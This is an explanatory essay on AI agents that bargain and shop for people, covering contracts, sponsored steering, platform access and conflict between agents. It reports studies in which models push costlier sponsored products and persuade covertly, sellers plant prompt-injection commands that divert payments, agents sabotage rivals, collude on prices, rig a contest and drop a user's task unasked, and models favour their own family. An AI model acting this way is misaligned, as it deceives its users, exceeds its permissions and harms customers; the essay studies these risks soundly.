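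So the user is normally responsible to the other party, and whether she can then recover the money from the agent's developer depends on other laws and on the terms she accepted when she signed up. It's also unsettled when an instruction given in advance, together with what the agent later does, amounts to consent to a contract's particular terms, a question raised in Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*. "Find me a flat under $1,600" clearly permits a search, but it's much less clear that it permits signing a two-year lease. Businesses can agree on such points beforehand. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted standard clauses for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute hasn't yet adopted them.

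A legal right is also of little use when enforcing it costs more than the deal is worth. Few people would sue over a $12 book. Small purchases therefore have to rely mostly on deposits and escrow, while the law matters more for a car or a lease.

### What the terms leave out

Even a contract that a court will enforce covers only what the parties wrote down. The decorator's contract can require two coats, but "take care around the windows" is harder to check, and a penalty for a missing coat gives him a reason to save time on the edges instead. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 analysis of this problem found that when only part of a job is easy to measure, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest. More photographs could help with the windows. They would help much less with a carer for an elderly parent, because an agent can log every visit and meal but not whether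 the carer was patient.

Unforeseen events are also difficult because agents may not plan for them in their contracts. Sajja and Zimmermann had models negotiate catering contracts in markets where prices jumped, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. The models could have specified what would happen after a shortfall, for example that the supplier could send a different dish or take the amount off the next bill, but none of their contracts did. In one of the most uncertain markets, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides. When told to add such clauses, the models did, but the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

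One Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped. A human caterer would probably have rung the customer to ask for more money, but the simulation didn't allow renegotiation. Real agents could renegotiate with almost no effort, which would help when both sides want to rescue the deal. But either side could also reopen the deal when the other was most exposed, as a decorator can by asking for more money once he has stripped the wallpaper. Employment avoids some of this by letting an employer decide later what the work will be, which is one reason firms exist.

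The parties can also agree in advance on who will decide what to do if something unexpected happens. In the board game, the judge rarely made mistakes, but the conversation always contained the answer it needed. If the decorator opens up a wall and finds damp that neither side knew about, the conversation won't contain an answer, and whoever decides has to choose which side pays for the repair.

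## Whose interests does a personal agent serve in practice?

In most experiments so far, agents worked for the people they represented because researchers set them up that way. But an agent that someone downloads or finds on a shopping site also has a supplier that needs to earn money from it. If the supplier earns more when a family buys one washing machine rather than another, the agent's advice may reflect that as well as the family's needs.

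### Bringing an agent or borrowing one

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent by who provides them. A "bring-your-own" agent goes with its user from site to site. A "bowling-shoe" agent, named after the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers, comes from the platform where the deal takes place. Rufus, the assistant inside Amazon's shop, is a bowling-shoe agent.

| | Agent the user brings | Agent the platform supplies |
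|---|---|---|
| Access | Reaches many sites, but a platform can slow it down or shut it out | Sees the platform's own data and tools, and little beyond them |
| Steering | The platform can't write its instructions, though its supplier can | The platform can favour its own products and leave out rivals |
| Portability | Carries the user's preferences and history between sites | Stays on the platform, which makes leaving harder |
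| Inspection | Hidden from the platform; the user sees what the supplier shows her | Mostly hidden from the user |

The woman looking for a flat would benefit from both agents. The listing site's agent may have data on which landlords never reply and which flats have stood empty for two months. Her own agent lacks that data, but it can search three rival sites and find the same flat for $50 a month less on one of them.

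Shahidi and colleagues expect an agent that the user brings herself to follow her preferences more closely than one a shop provides. But they also assume that few people will build their own models, so her agent will come from a company too, and she is partly choosing between the shop's interests and a software supplier's.

### How the supplier earns its money

Suppose two washing machines would suit a family equally well, one at $400 and one at $600. If the family pays $10 a month for its agent, the agent's supplier earns the same whichever machine they buy. But the supplier pays for the computing used to check each extra shop, so it makes more profit if the agent stops looking early.

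If the shops pay the supplier a 5% commission instead, it earns $20 on the cheaper machine and $30 on the more expensive one. The family would spend $200 more so that the supplier could earn another $10. Shops that refuse to pay commission might not appear in the results. A commission does less harm to a seller, because it rises with the price she gets.

With advertising, the maker of the $600 machine pays to have it recommended, and the agent's supplier holds back mainly because the family might notice and leave. Bundling works more slowly. An agent that comes free with a delivery membership makes money for its supplier by keeping members subscribed, so it may recommend whatever the membership covers and never mention that the family rarely uses its membership.

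Shahidi and colleagues think percentage fees suit AI agents less well than human ones. People pay estate agents a percentage partly because good agents are scarce and partly because the fee makes them work harder. Software is cheap to copy and doesn't need motivating. But the supplier still decides how much computing each task gets, so fees might rise with the stakes. A fee based on the money saved would in principle reward suppliers for saving people money, but a supplier could also collect it by steering people to products with inflated list prices.

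Shahidi and colleagues also suggest that agents could end up free and funded by advertising, as search engines are. By April 2026, OpenAI had started showing advertisements in ChatGPT.

### What agents buy when nobody is paying them

Agents can choose badly even without a sponsor. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from a mock online shop they had built. Each page showed eight products of one type, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four, and the instructions asked for a good choice for a typical person. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types, shuffling the positions and randomly changing prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Because the changes were random, differences in product quality couldn't explain a badge's effect on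 sales.

The table shows how changes would affect the chance that an agent picks a product it would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The last row combines two of the estimated effects.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
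| Moved from bottom row to top row, with "Sponsored" label | about 25% | about 20% | about 11% |

Shahidi and colleagues expect capable agents to resist advertising that carries no information, and the first row supports this. The last row is less encouraging, because advertisers on shopping sites mostly buy a better position. With two of the three models, the benefit of the better position far outweighed the harm from the label.

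The platform also decides which products get the "Overall Pick" badge. In a real shop the badge may reflect sales or returns, so an agent has some reason to follow it. But agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 gave it so much weight that a product with the badge could cost 92% more and sell as well as it would without the badge. A platform can therefore steer an agent by changing what it sees, without changing its instructions.

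Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped. Telling them to care about price as well weakened the badge's effect, though products at the top of the page kept some of their advantage. These are 2025 models, and newer releases made fewer obvious mistakes, such as missing the cheapest of several otherwise identical products. But newer models aren't always less biased. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top one.

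### What sponsors can buy

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, tested what happens when the company running an assistant asks it to favour a sponsor. They had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant, with background instructions suggesting that they prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission. A model could therefore put the customer first without disobeying an order. When the customer asked for a recommendation, each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

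Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers whose messages suggested a well-paid job and to 49% of those who seemed poorer. In another test, where the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended it 71% of the time.

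In these tests the airline-ticket company wrote the instructions, so it was also a principal, and perhaps the main one. The customer could not tell this from the conversation.

People who know about this problem have an easy defence, which is to ask the agent to compare the products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and added a user request of roughly twenty words. The extra pull towards the sponsored product disappeared in every model, except when the sponsor was harmful. In that case a comparison doesn't help, because the user would be better off with none of the products. The defence also depends on the user reading the comparison, and an agent that buys on its own may never show them one.

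In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either an ordinary search page or a chat with one of five leading models. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one |
|---|---|
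| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Chatting with the model made little difference unless it was instructed to sell. In conversations that ended with the user choosing a sponsored book, the model tended to have played down the other books by adding caveats or giving them a flat one-line description. Labelling sponsored books didn't reliably help, perhaps because a label on one book doesn't show that the model has undersold the rest.

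It's harder to say how much the readers lost. The researchers offered everyone $1 in place of the book, and those persuaded to choose a sponsored book kept it about as often as the others. That test would miss small losses, and participants got all the books for free. In Wu and colleagues' setting, by contrast, the customer would pay nearly double for an otherwise equal flight.

A platform can also steer people before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) shows in a simulation that an agent's choice of which question to ask can favour a sponsor. Suppose the maker of the lightest suitcase on the market pays the platform. The agent asks a customer how much weight matters, but doesn't ask about durability, which she cares about more. She truthfully answers "quite a lot", and the agent recommends the sponsor's suitcase. The software that makes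 the final recommendation needs no information about the sponsor, so someone who checked only that step would find nothing wrong.

Some bias appears without a sponsor, so a subscription wouldn't remove it. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which users asked for research to help them choose between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer. Claude models presented the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, their maker, than when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 cited a well-known paper on how people can make a dull job more interesting in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving it.

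### Text written for the agent

The other side of a deal can also try to take over an agent. A language model receives both its user's instructions and a seller's listing as text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell which instructions to follow. A seller can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent will read. This technique claimed the most value in Vaccaro and colleagues' contest. For example, a listing could include a sentence, invisible to people, that tells any agent reading it to disregard competitors.

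Sellers can also influence a buying agent in milder ways that break no obvious rule. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. Rewriting the description once raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a few had a large one. A new description of a phone cover, for example, raised its share by 23.6 points with Gemini.

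Resistance to outright planted commands varies widely between models. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, the strongest of these commands diverted every payment to the attacker when the buyers' agents ran on GPT-4o, but didn't affect agents running on Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are old, and attackers have also had time to improve.

Even a small failure rate matters when an agent searches widely. Suppose one listing in a thousand contains a planted command and each command works one time in ten. An agent that reads ten listings has about a 0.1% chance of obeying one. An agent that reads all 4,000 flats in the city will meet about four planted commands, and the chance that at least one works is about a third. The agent's supplier can limit the damage by keeping payment details away from the part of the software that reads listings, or by asking the user to confirm large payments.

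A platform that screens its sellers can remove many of these listings before any agent sees them. This screening is an advantage of a borrowed agent and complicates the argument for letting every agent onto every platform.

### Why platforms turn agents away

In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) describe two ways the market could develop. In an open "web of agents", any person's agent could deal with any business's agent, as any browser can open any website. In "agentic walled gardens", a few large companies would supply the agents and decide whom they could deal with, as app stores do now. Meta's free agents for businesses on Facebook and Instagram, launched in March 2025, were available only to people using Meta's own platforms.

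Walled gardens can filter out fraud and insure people against an agent's mistakes. They also let the owner charge for access, and Rothschild and colleagues think paid ranking is very likely wherever one company controls how agents find businesses. An open system needs common standards that companies and governments agree on and a way to find trustworthy agents, but no single company has much reason to pay for either.

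Platforms have several motives for blocking outside agents. A shop that earns money from advertising loses some of it when software browses in place of customers. It also learns less about its customers and has fewer chances to steer them. Other motives are less self-interested. Agents create traffic that the site has to pay for, and a shop may reasonably want to know whether it is dealing with a person.

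Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, involves most of these motives. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon in the user's account. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for hiding when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out in March 2026, and the federal appeals court for the western states paused the order within days.

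On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order, ruling that the person directing an agent is the one who visits the site. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the technical design mattered. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests Amazon's pages from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the assistant out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continues in the district court.

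The ruling protects outside agents less than it may seem to. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's briefing, stresses that the court decided on the facts of this case. An agent that contacts Amazon from its supplier's servers might fare worse. Amazon can still set rules for its site in its terms of service. Since the court treats the shopper as the visitor, a breach of those terms would presumably be hers, and Amazon could close her account. It could also redesign its pages so that outside agents work badly on them.

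### Would people leave a disloyal agent?

Krier hopes that competition will drive out bad agents, but that depends on people noticing them, and Project Deal's participants didn't. Steering seems just as hard to spot. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to persuade, only 22% of readers said they had noticed any bias. When the chatbots also had to hide it, 15% said so.

People would learn slowly from experience alone whether an agent favors sponsored products. Suppose a fifth of products are sponsored, and one agent picks them 20% of the time while another picks them 28% of the time. Telling the two apart reliably takes about 440 purchases with each. A household making ten purchases a month, split between the two agents, would need more than seven years, and it would have to know which products were sponsored.

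People do react when they learn they have been steered. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted, the share of readers who preferred their book to the $1 fell by about five percentage points among those the chatbot had tried to persuade, but barely changed among those who had used ordinary search. Competition might therefore work if a consumer organisation tested agents for steering as well as comparing their prices.

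### Loyalty by law, and how to check it

The law already imposes duties on people who act for others. A lawyer generally can't take money from the other side without her client's informed consent, and she has to keep the client's secrets. If an AI agent is only a tool, as DeMott argues, it can't owe anyone such duties, but lawmakers could impose them on the company that supplies it. They might forbid payments that depend on what the user buys. They might also stop a company that both supplies agents and sells goods from using information from one business in the other. Otherwise, if a renter tells a listing site's agent the highest rent she would pay, the company could use that figure when advising her landlord.

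The main objection to banning sponsored agents is that somebody has to pay for the agent. Britain banned commissions on most retail investment advice at the end of 2012, and regulators later worried that people with small savings were going without advice. A ban on sponsored agents could likewise leave people who won't pay $10 a month without an agent. Requiring disclosure would do less harm, but more than half of the readers in Salvi and colleagues' study still chose a sponsored book after being warned. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals and letting independent auditors examine the instructions that companies give their models. An auditor who reads the instructions would catch an order to push certain airlines, but the tilt towards Anthropic's job offers might not be written down anywhere.

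Interoperability rules would require platforms to admit outside agents on the same terms as their own, and perhaps let users take their stored preferences to a rival. People could then switch agents more easily, but an outside agent could still take commissions on every site it visits. Platforms would object to the cost of the traffic. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already lets site owners charge automated visitors for each page. A small charge would cover the cost, but platforms could set it high enough to keep outside agents out.

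Independent testing would support all of these measures, because a court or a customer needs evidence that one agent serves its users worse than another. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards showing how strongly each agent responds to price, ratings, position and badges. Testers should also vary the customer, since Wu and colleagues' models sent well-off people to the expensive flight more often. They would need to examine the whole conversation, or they would miss the question about the suitcase's weight. Companies might tune their agents to behave well when they recognise a test, as Shahidi and colleagues warn of benchmarks generally, so testers should shop under ordinary customers' names. They would also have to repeat the tests after every update, because a new version of the same model can favour products at the opposite end of the page.

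## Does loyalty to one person make conflict between people worse?

Two agents can each serve their principal faithfully and still leave both principals worse off than two agents more willing to compromise would have. Suppose two sisters, Maya and Rosa, own a café and want to end their partnership. The café would sell for $100,000 more as a running business than its ovens and tables would sell for separately, but the sisters can sell it whole only if they first agree how to share that $100,000. Each sister sends an agent to negotiate the split.

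### A game over 100 units

Count each $1,000 as one unit, so the agents have 100 units to divide. A reasonable agent looks for a fair split and gives ground when the other side pushes. A tough agent demands more and holds out. Two reasonable agents settle at 50 each, and a tough agent takes 70 from a reasonable one. Two tough agents sometimes deadlock, in which case nobody gets anything, but when they do settle they split evenly. If they settle 70% of the time, each sister gets 35 units on average. Maya's results look like this:

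| | Rosa's agent is reasonable | Rosa's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's agent is reasonable | 50 | 30 |
| Maya's agent is tough | 70 | 35 |

Maya does better with a tough agent whichever kind Rosa sends, and the same is true for Rosa. So both send tough agents, and together they lose 30 of the 100 units. Two strangers who each kept their own book instead of swapping were in the same position, but here nobody has broken a promise. Each agent got its principal the most it could, given what the other agent was doing.

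The trap depends on how often two tough agents settle. If they settle less than 60% of the time, each sister gets less than 30 units on average, so Maya would do better to send a reasonable agent against a tough one and take the 30. Each sister then wants to be tough only if the other isn't. If neither can see the other's choice, each has to choose at random, with odds that neither would gain by changing. At a 50% settlement rate, each sister picks a tough agent 80% of the time and expects 34 units. At a 20% rate, each picks one 50% of the time and expects 40. The sisters do better at the lower settlement rate because the greater risk of no deal makes them less likely to send tough agents.

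If the choice is visible, whoever commits first gets the better deal. Once Rosa sees that Maya's agent will not budge, her best reply is to accept 30. Thomas Schelling described this advantage in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator gains by being visibly unable to give way, and can do this by sending an agent whose instructions nobody can change, or one with motives of its own. In Schelling's car insurance example, a driver who threatens to sue over a dent may not bother, but an insurance company has to keep its word so that people believe its threats after later accidents.

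Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, showed that when both sides choose their delegates this way, both can lose while outsiders gain. In their model, the owners of two competing firms each hire a manager and can reward sales as well as profit. A manager who is rewarded for sales raises output, and the rival firm cuts back. With linear demand, an owner who rewards sales when her rival does not raises her own profit by 12.5% and cuts the rival's by 44%. When both owners reward sales, each firm's profit falls by 28%, and customers get 20% more goods at a lower price. The result reverses if the firms compete by setting prices for slightly different products. Owners then gain by hiring less aggressive managers, and customers pay more.

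### What lawyers can teach

Human lawyers are the closest precedent. In *Disputing Through Agents*, Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin (1994) found that lawyers can make disputes worse, as many people suspect, but can also ease them. In a lawsuit, each side can hand over documents willingly or resist every request. Both save money if both cooperate, but either side gains by resisting when the other cooperates. The two clients will probably never meet in court again, so neither has much reason to cooperate.

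Lawyers on opposite sides of a dispute may face each other for decades. A client who hires a lawyer with a reputation for fair dealing is in effect promising to deal fairly, since the lawyer won't damage that reputation for one case. If he later decides not to deal fairly, he has to replace her, and the other side will notice and prepare for a fight. Gilson and Mnookin thought this worked best where the same lawyers keep meeting, as in local family law, and less well in big commercial cases, where keeping one large client can matter more to a lawyer than what her opponents think of her. Lawyers who charge by the hour also earn more when a dispute drags on.

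An AI agent could offer the same kind of commitment. Suppose a supplier sells an agent that is reasonable towards others of its kind and tough towards everyone else. If both sisters choose it, each gets 50 units. If Rosa switches to an agent that is tough towards everyone, Maya's agent turns tough as well and Rosa expects 35. Maya also expects 35, the same as if she had chosen a tough agent herself, so she risks nothing by choosing the new one. The agent must be able to recognise what kind of agent it has met, and attestation might provide the proof. A contract enforced by software is another way out of the trap.

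It is less clear whether AI agents can earn reputations as lawyers do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study of how groups of Claude agents behave, observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose". A user can also rewrite her agent's instructions overnight without having to tell anyone, unlike a client who fires his lawyer.

A supplier might do better than a single agent. A model that bargains for a million people builds up a record far faster than any lawyer, and its copies behave alike. When Anthropic had 30 agents start work on the same computer game, 18 of them chose the same name for their separate versions of the code. How one copy treats people is therefore decent evidence of how another will, at least until the supplier updates the model. A supplier could also sell a mode that users can't override while it is on, and tell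 the other side if a user switches it off.

Agents would also have to notice who deserves a bad reputation. In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude agent relied on reports from four scouts to make decisions, such as which route to take. One scout lied part of the time. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

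An agent that catches a cheat has to refuse to deal with it, giving up a trade that might have been good. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), a research plan by the psychologist Sydney Levine and the economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna, points out that punishing a defector usually leaves the punisher worse off. Among agents, the designers decide who bears that loss. A supplier could have all its agents refuse a known cheat, which would spread the loss over all its users.

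### What may a loyal agent do?

People who agree that an agent should be loyal can still disagree about how loyal. On the strictest view, it should serve only its user. Wyse and colleagues' basic reason for putting the user first is that someone who shares her bank details with an agent doesn't want it to donate her savings to charity, or to accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely.

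Krier sets two nested limits on that loyalty. The outer one is the law, so an agent can't help with fraud even if its user wants it to. Inside that are the provider's rules, which a company may make as strict as it likes. Within both limits, the agent works for its user alone. Krier also wants users to tune their agents closely, and cites research in which people expected an agent to keep to their own ethical limits and protect their public reputation. A user who hates haggling could therefore have a gentle agent without any rule requiring one.

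A third view is that agents should also give some weight to the other side, or to outsiders whom the deal affects. The three views lead to different conduct when Maya's agent sells the café to a stranger:

| Tactic | User is the only master | Law and provider's rules come first | Agent also weighs the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the oven is two years old when it is twelve | Yes, if it pays | No, since this is fraud | No |
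| Says Maya won't go below $300,000 when she would | Yes | Usually, unless the provider forbids it | Rarely |
| Threatens to sue over a genuine unpaid bill | Yes | Yes | Only after trying to settle |

Lies about facts are the easiest to rule out, because someone can check the facts. Bluffs about the worst deal a person would accept are harder to rule out. American professional rules forbid lawyers to lie about material facts, but they usually don't treat a statement about the lowest settlement a client would accept as a statement of material fact. A provider of AI agents could be stricter and forbid its agents to bluff, but that would put its own users at a disadvantage.

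The earlier game, in which an owner and a buyer with private values between $0 and $100 each name a price, shows how large that cost could be. When both agents name their users' true values, each side gains $8.33 on average, including pairs that don't trade. When both exaggerate by the most profitable amount, each gains $7.03. But if only the owner's agent is honest, and the buyer's agent knows it, the owner gains $3.70 and the buyer $11.11. The honest agent would cost its user nearly half of what she would gain if both exaggerated, although the two sides together would gain slightly more.

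Krier relies on competition to keep agents loyal, but here it would hurt the honest provider, and in the café game it would reward whoever sold the toughest agent. So a rule against tactics that benefit one side at the other's expense belongs in the outer layer, where it binds every provider.

Even if a universal ban on bluffing requires agents to report their users' limits truthfully, people will start giving their own agents false ones. The owner who would take $40 tells her agent $51.67, the agent honestly passes it on, and both sides are back to gaining $7.03. The ban would work only where an agent knows its user too well to be misled, and she could avoid that by hiring an agent that doesn't know her.

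Agents could also make threats easier to believe, and there may be many more of them. The other side can doubt a person's threat to sue because suing takes months of effort, but an agent could prepare the claim in minutes. Threatening to sue over a genuine claim is lawful, and without such threats many people would never get paid. An agent that cares about the other side would make fewer threats and might also give in to more of those it receives.

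An agent that gives weight to the other side's interests is easy to exploit unless it has a firm limit. Suppose the used book's owner has an agent that counts each dollar the buyer gains as 50 cents gained by her. The book is worth $4 to her and $12 to him. If the agent gives it away, she loses $4 and he gains $12, which the agent counts as $6. So it would give the book away rather than keep it, and the buyer can strengthen his case by claiming that the book is worth $20 to him. A sensible version would never accept less than $4, and would consider the buyer's interests only when choosing among prices above that.

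Today's models may already be soft bargainers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found that people tended to insist on fair exchanges, while language models offered concessions to win acceptance. It warns that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation, and that those that push too hard risk rejection and mistrust. But the language models it studied included GPT-4o, released in 2024, and some newer models in Erdogan and colleagues' experiments took nearly everything when the rules let them.

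The case for weighing outsiders' interests is stronger. The buyer has his own agent, but if Maya sells to the owner of a late-night bar, nobody represents the neighbours who would live above it. Levine and Muthukrishna's project plans to judge agents' agreements by explicit standards of fairness, such as whether the people affected could have agreed to them. But the agent's own sense of fairness may be unreliable. The Centre for Human Progress cites a 2026 study by Tennant and colleagues that gave four leading models the same moral considerations in a different order. This changed between 0% and 22% of their judgments, depending on the model, and a clever opponent could exploit that.

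### What Anthropic asked the lawyers

Anthropic has been looking for rules for agents that fall between full advocacy and even-handedness. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report relaying the *Financial Times*, writes that the company consulted law firms about how lawyers push a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The uses it has in mind range from haggling over goods to negotiating a pay offer. One idea was for users to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, setting out the agent's task and rules. The company was also considering how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". According to 凤凰网, Anthropic wants "negotiation norms" for dealings between models, and it declined to comment to the newspaper.

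A signed mandate would show the other side that the agent has authority, and a court could consult it later. It wouldn't stop the café game, because people could just as easily sign a mandate telling their agent to be tough as one telling it to be fair.

The Project Swap report, as Colliander describes it, also draws on rules from other professions: American stockbrokers must seek the best price available, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. It suggests that AI agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether an agent has understood its client. These rules protect the client but would do little for the other party.

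### When agents fight over one thing

Anthropic's August study tested what agents do when their orders can't all be carried out. Researchers had three copies of the same model rewrite one piece of server software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Over the next four hours, the agents kept overwriting each other's work. Each soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They shut down each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

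The researchers ran this 120 times for each model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though the agents often locked the others out first. In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained their conflicting orders and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", meaning a background program it had hidden.

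The set-up left the agents little to do but fight, so this result doesn't prove that loyalty leads to conflict. The server could run only one language at a time, so there was no price or middle ground to agree on. Every agent also had full control of the machine and could delete the others' accounts, which agents negotiating a lease can't do. The improvement between models is encouraging, although Anthropic stresses that more capable agents can also use force faster.

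Agents that think alike can do damage without being hostile. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they sent requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other in the same round.

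Lawsuits offer some evidence of how loyal advice affects people already in conflict. According to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complain that disputes are harder to settle when clients consult AI, because those clients arrive with unrealistic hopes and irrelevant cases. These clients also second-guess their lawyers more often, so the lawyers aren't neutral, but simple arithmetic supports their worry.

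Suppose a homeowner claims $20,000 from a builder over a botched kitchen, and a trial would cost each of them $4,000. She thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, so she expects $10,000 from a trial after costs. The builder puts her chance at 40% and expects to lose $12,000 including costs. Both would prefer any settlement between $10,000 and $12,000 to a trial. If an eager assistant persuades her that her chance is 85%, she won't take less than $13,000, so they go to court.

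Cheaper lawsuits have the same effect. If agents cut the cost of a trial to $1,000 each, she wants at least $13,000 even at her original estimate of 70%, and the builder will pay at most $9,000. In general, two sides can settle only if the gap between their estimates, multiplied by the claim, is no more than their combined costs. Agents would help if they narrowed that gap by telling their users how weak their cases were. A good lawyer does this as part of being loyal to a client, but an agent may not if its supplier wants to keep users happy.

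### When agents get on too well

Loyal agents can also cooperate at the expense of people outside the deal. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell the same product, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one told the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents watched a public list of prices and matched each other to the penny. Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also observed groups of agents behaving as if they were colluding without any explicit agreement.

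Each of Anthropic's agents served its seller well, at the customers' expense. If competition would have kept the price just above a wholesale cost of $10 and the sellers settle on $15, every customer pays nearly $5 more. Krier's outer layer addresses only part of this problem. American law forbids rivals to agree on prices, but it generally allows a shop to copy the price next door. An agent that also considered customers' interests might hold back, but its seller would lose sales or margin to rivals whose agents didn't.

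Agents that go easy on agents like themselves helped the sisters, but they would also be useful to a cartel. When Maya's and Rosa's agents avoid a deadlock, the café's buyer gets a running business and nobody else loses, whereas a cartel's customers pay more. Regulators could allow agents to cooperate on dividing a gain and forbid them from jointly setting what outsiders pay, though many deals do some of both.

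Agents can also cooperate against the people they represent. In several runs with Mythos 5, the three agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust favoured measures on which Rust would probably win, and took care that its choice didn't look self-serving. Rust won, and the losing agents gave up the task their users had set them. This ended the fighting, and a user who wanted a working server might be grateful. But if a user had needed the software in Go for a reason she hadn't mentioned, her agent would have given that up without asking her, though asking would have taken only a minute.

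Agreeing too readily also does harm when everybody wants the same outcome. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and gave all four some shared evidence that pointed to the wrong choice. Each agent also had a fact that the others lacked, and these facts together pointed to the right choice. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running on other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. In the groups that chose wrongly, agents either kept their own fact to themselves or dropped it once the group seemed to agree. Four flatmates whose agents chose a home this way could end up in the wrong one because an agent withheld or dropped an objection that only it knew about.

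Loyalty could weaken further if agents care about each other. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models in seven settings for signs that they considered another AI's welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for copies from their own model family than for others. Opus 4.8 also did more to help an agent when that agent expressed more distress or when helping required less sacrifice. If this carries over to negotiation, two agents running on the same model could mildly favour each other without their users asking for it, and a seller could profit by having its agent express distress. Lawyers' rules against representing both sides of a dispute address a similar conflict of interest.

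A supplier can test each agent alone and still miss all of this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. It also predicts that getting agents to cooperate will be difficult to balance with keeping them from colluding or fighting.

### When loyalty does little harm

How much value two loyal agents can destroy depends on how much one can take from the other. In the café game, a tough agent takes 20 units from a reasonable one. Toughness is the best reply to toughness only if that amount exceeds 50 units times the chance of deadlock, which is 15 units when the chance is 30%. The trap of both agents being tough can therefore exist only when the chance of deadlock is below 40%, so the sisters together lose fewer than 40 units on average. If a tough agent could take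 only 2 units, the chance would have to be below 4%, and the average loss would be under 4 units.

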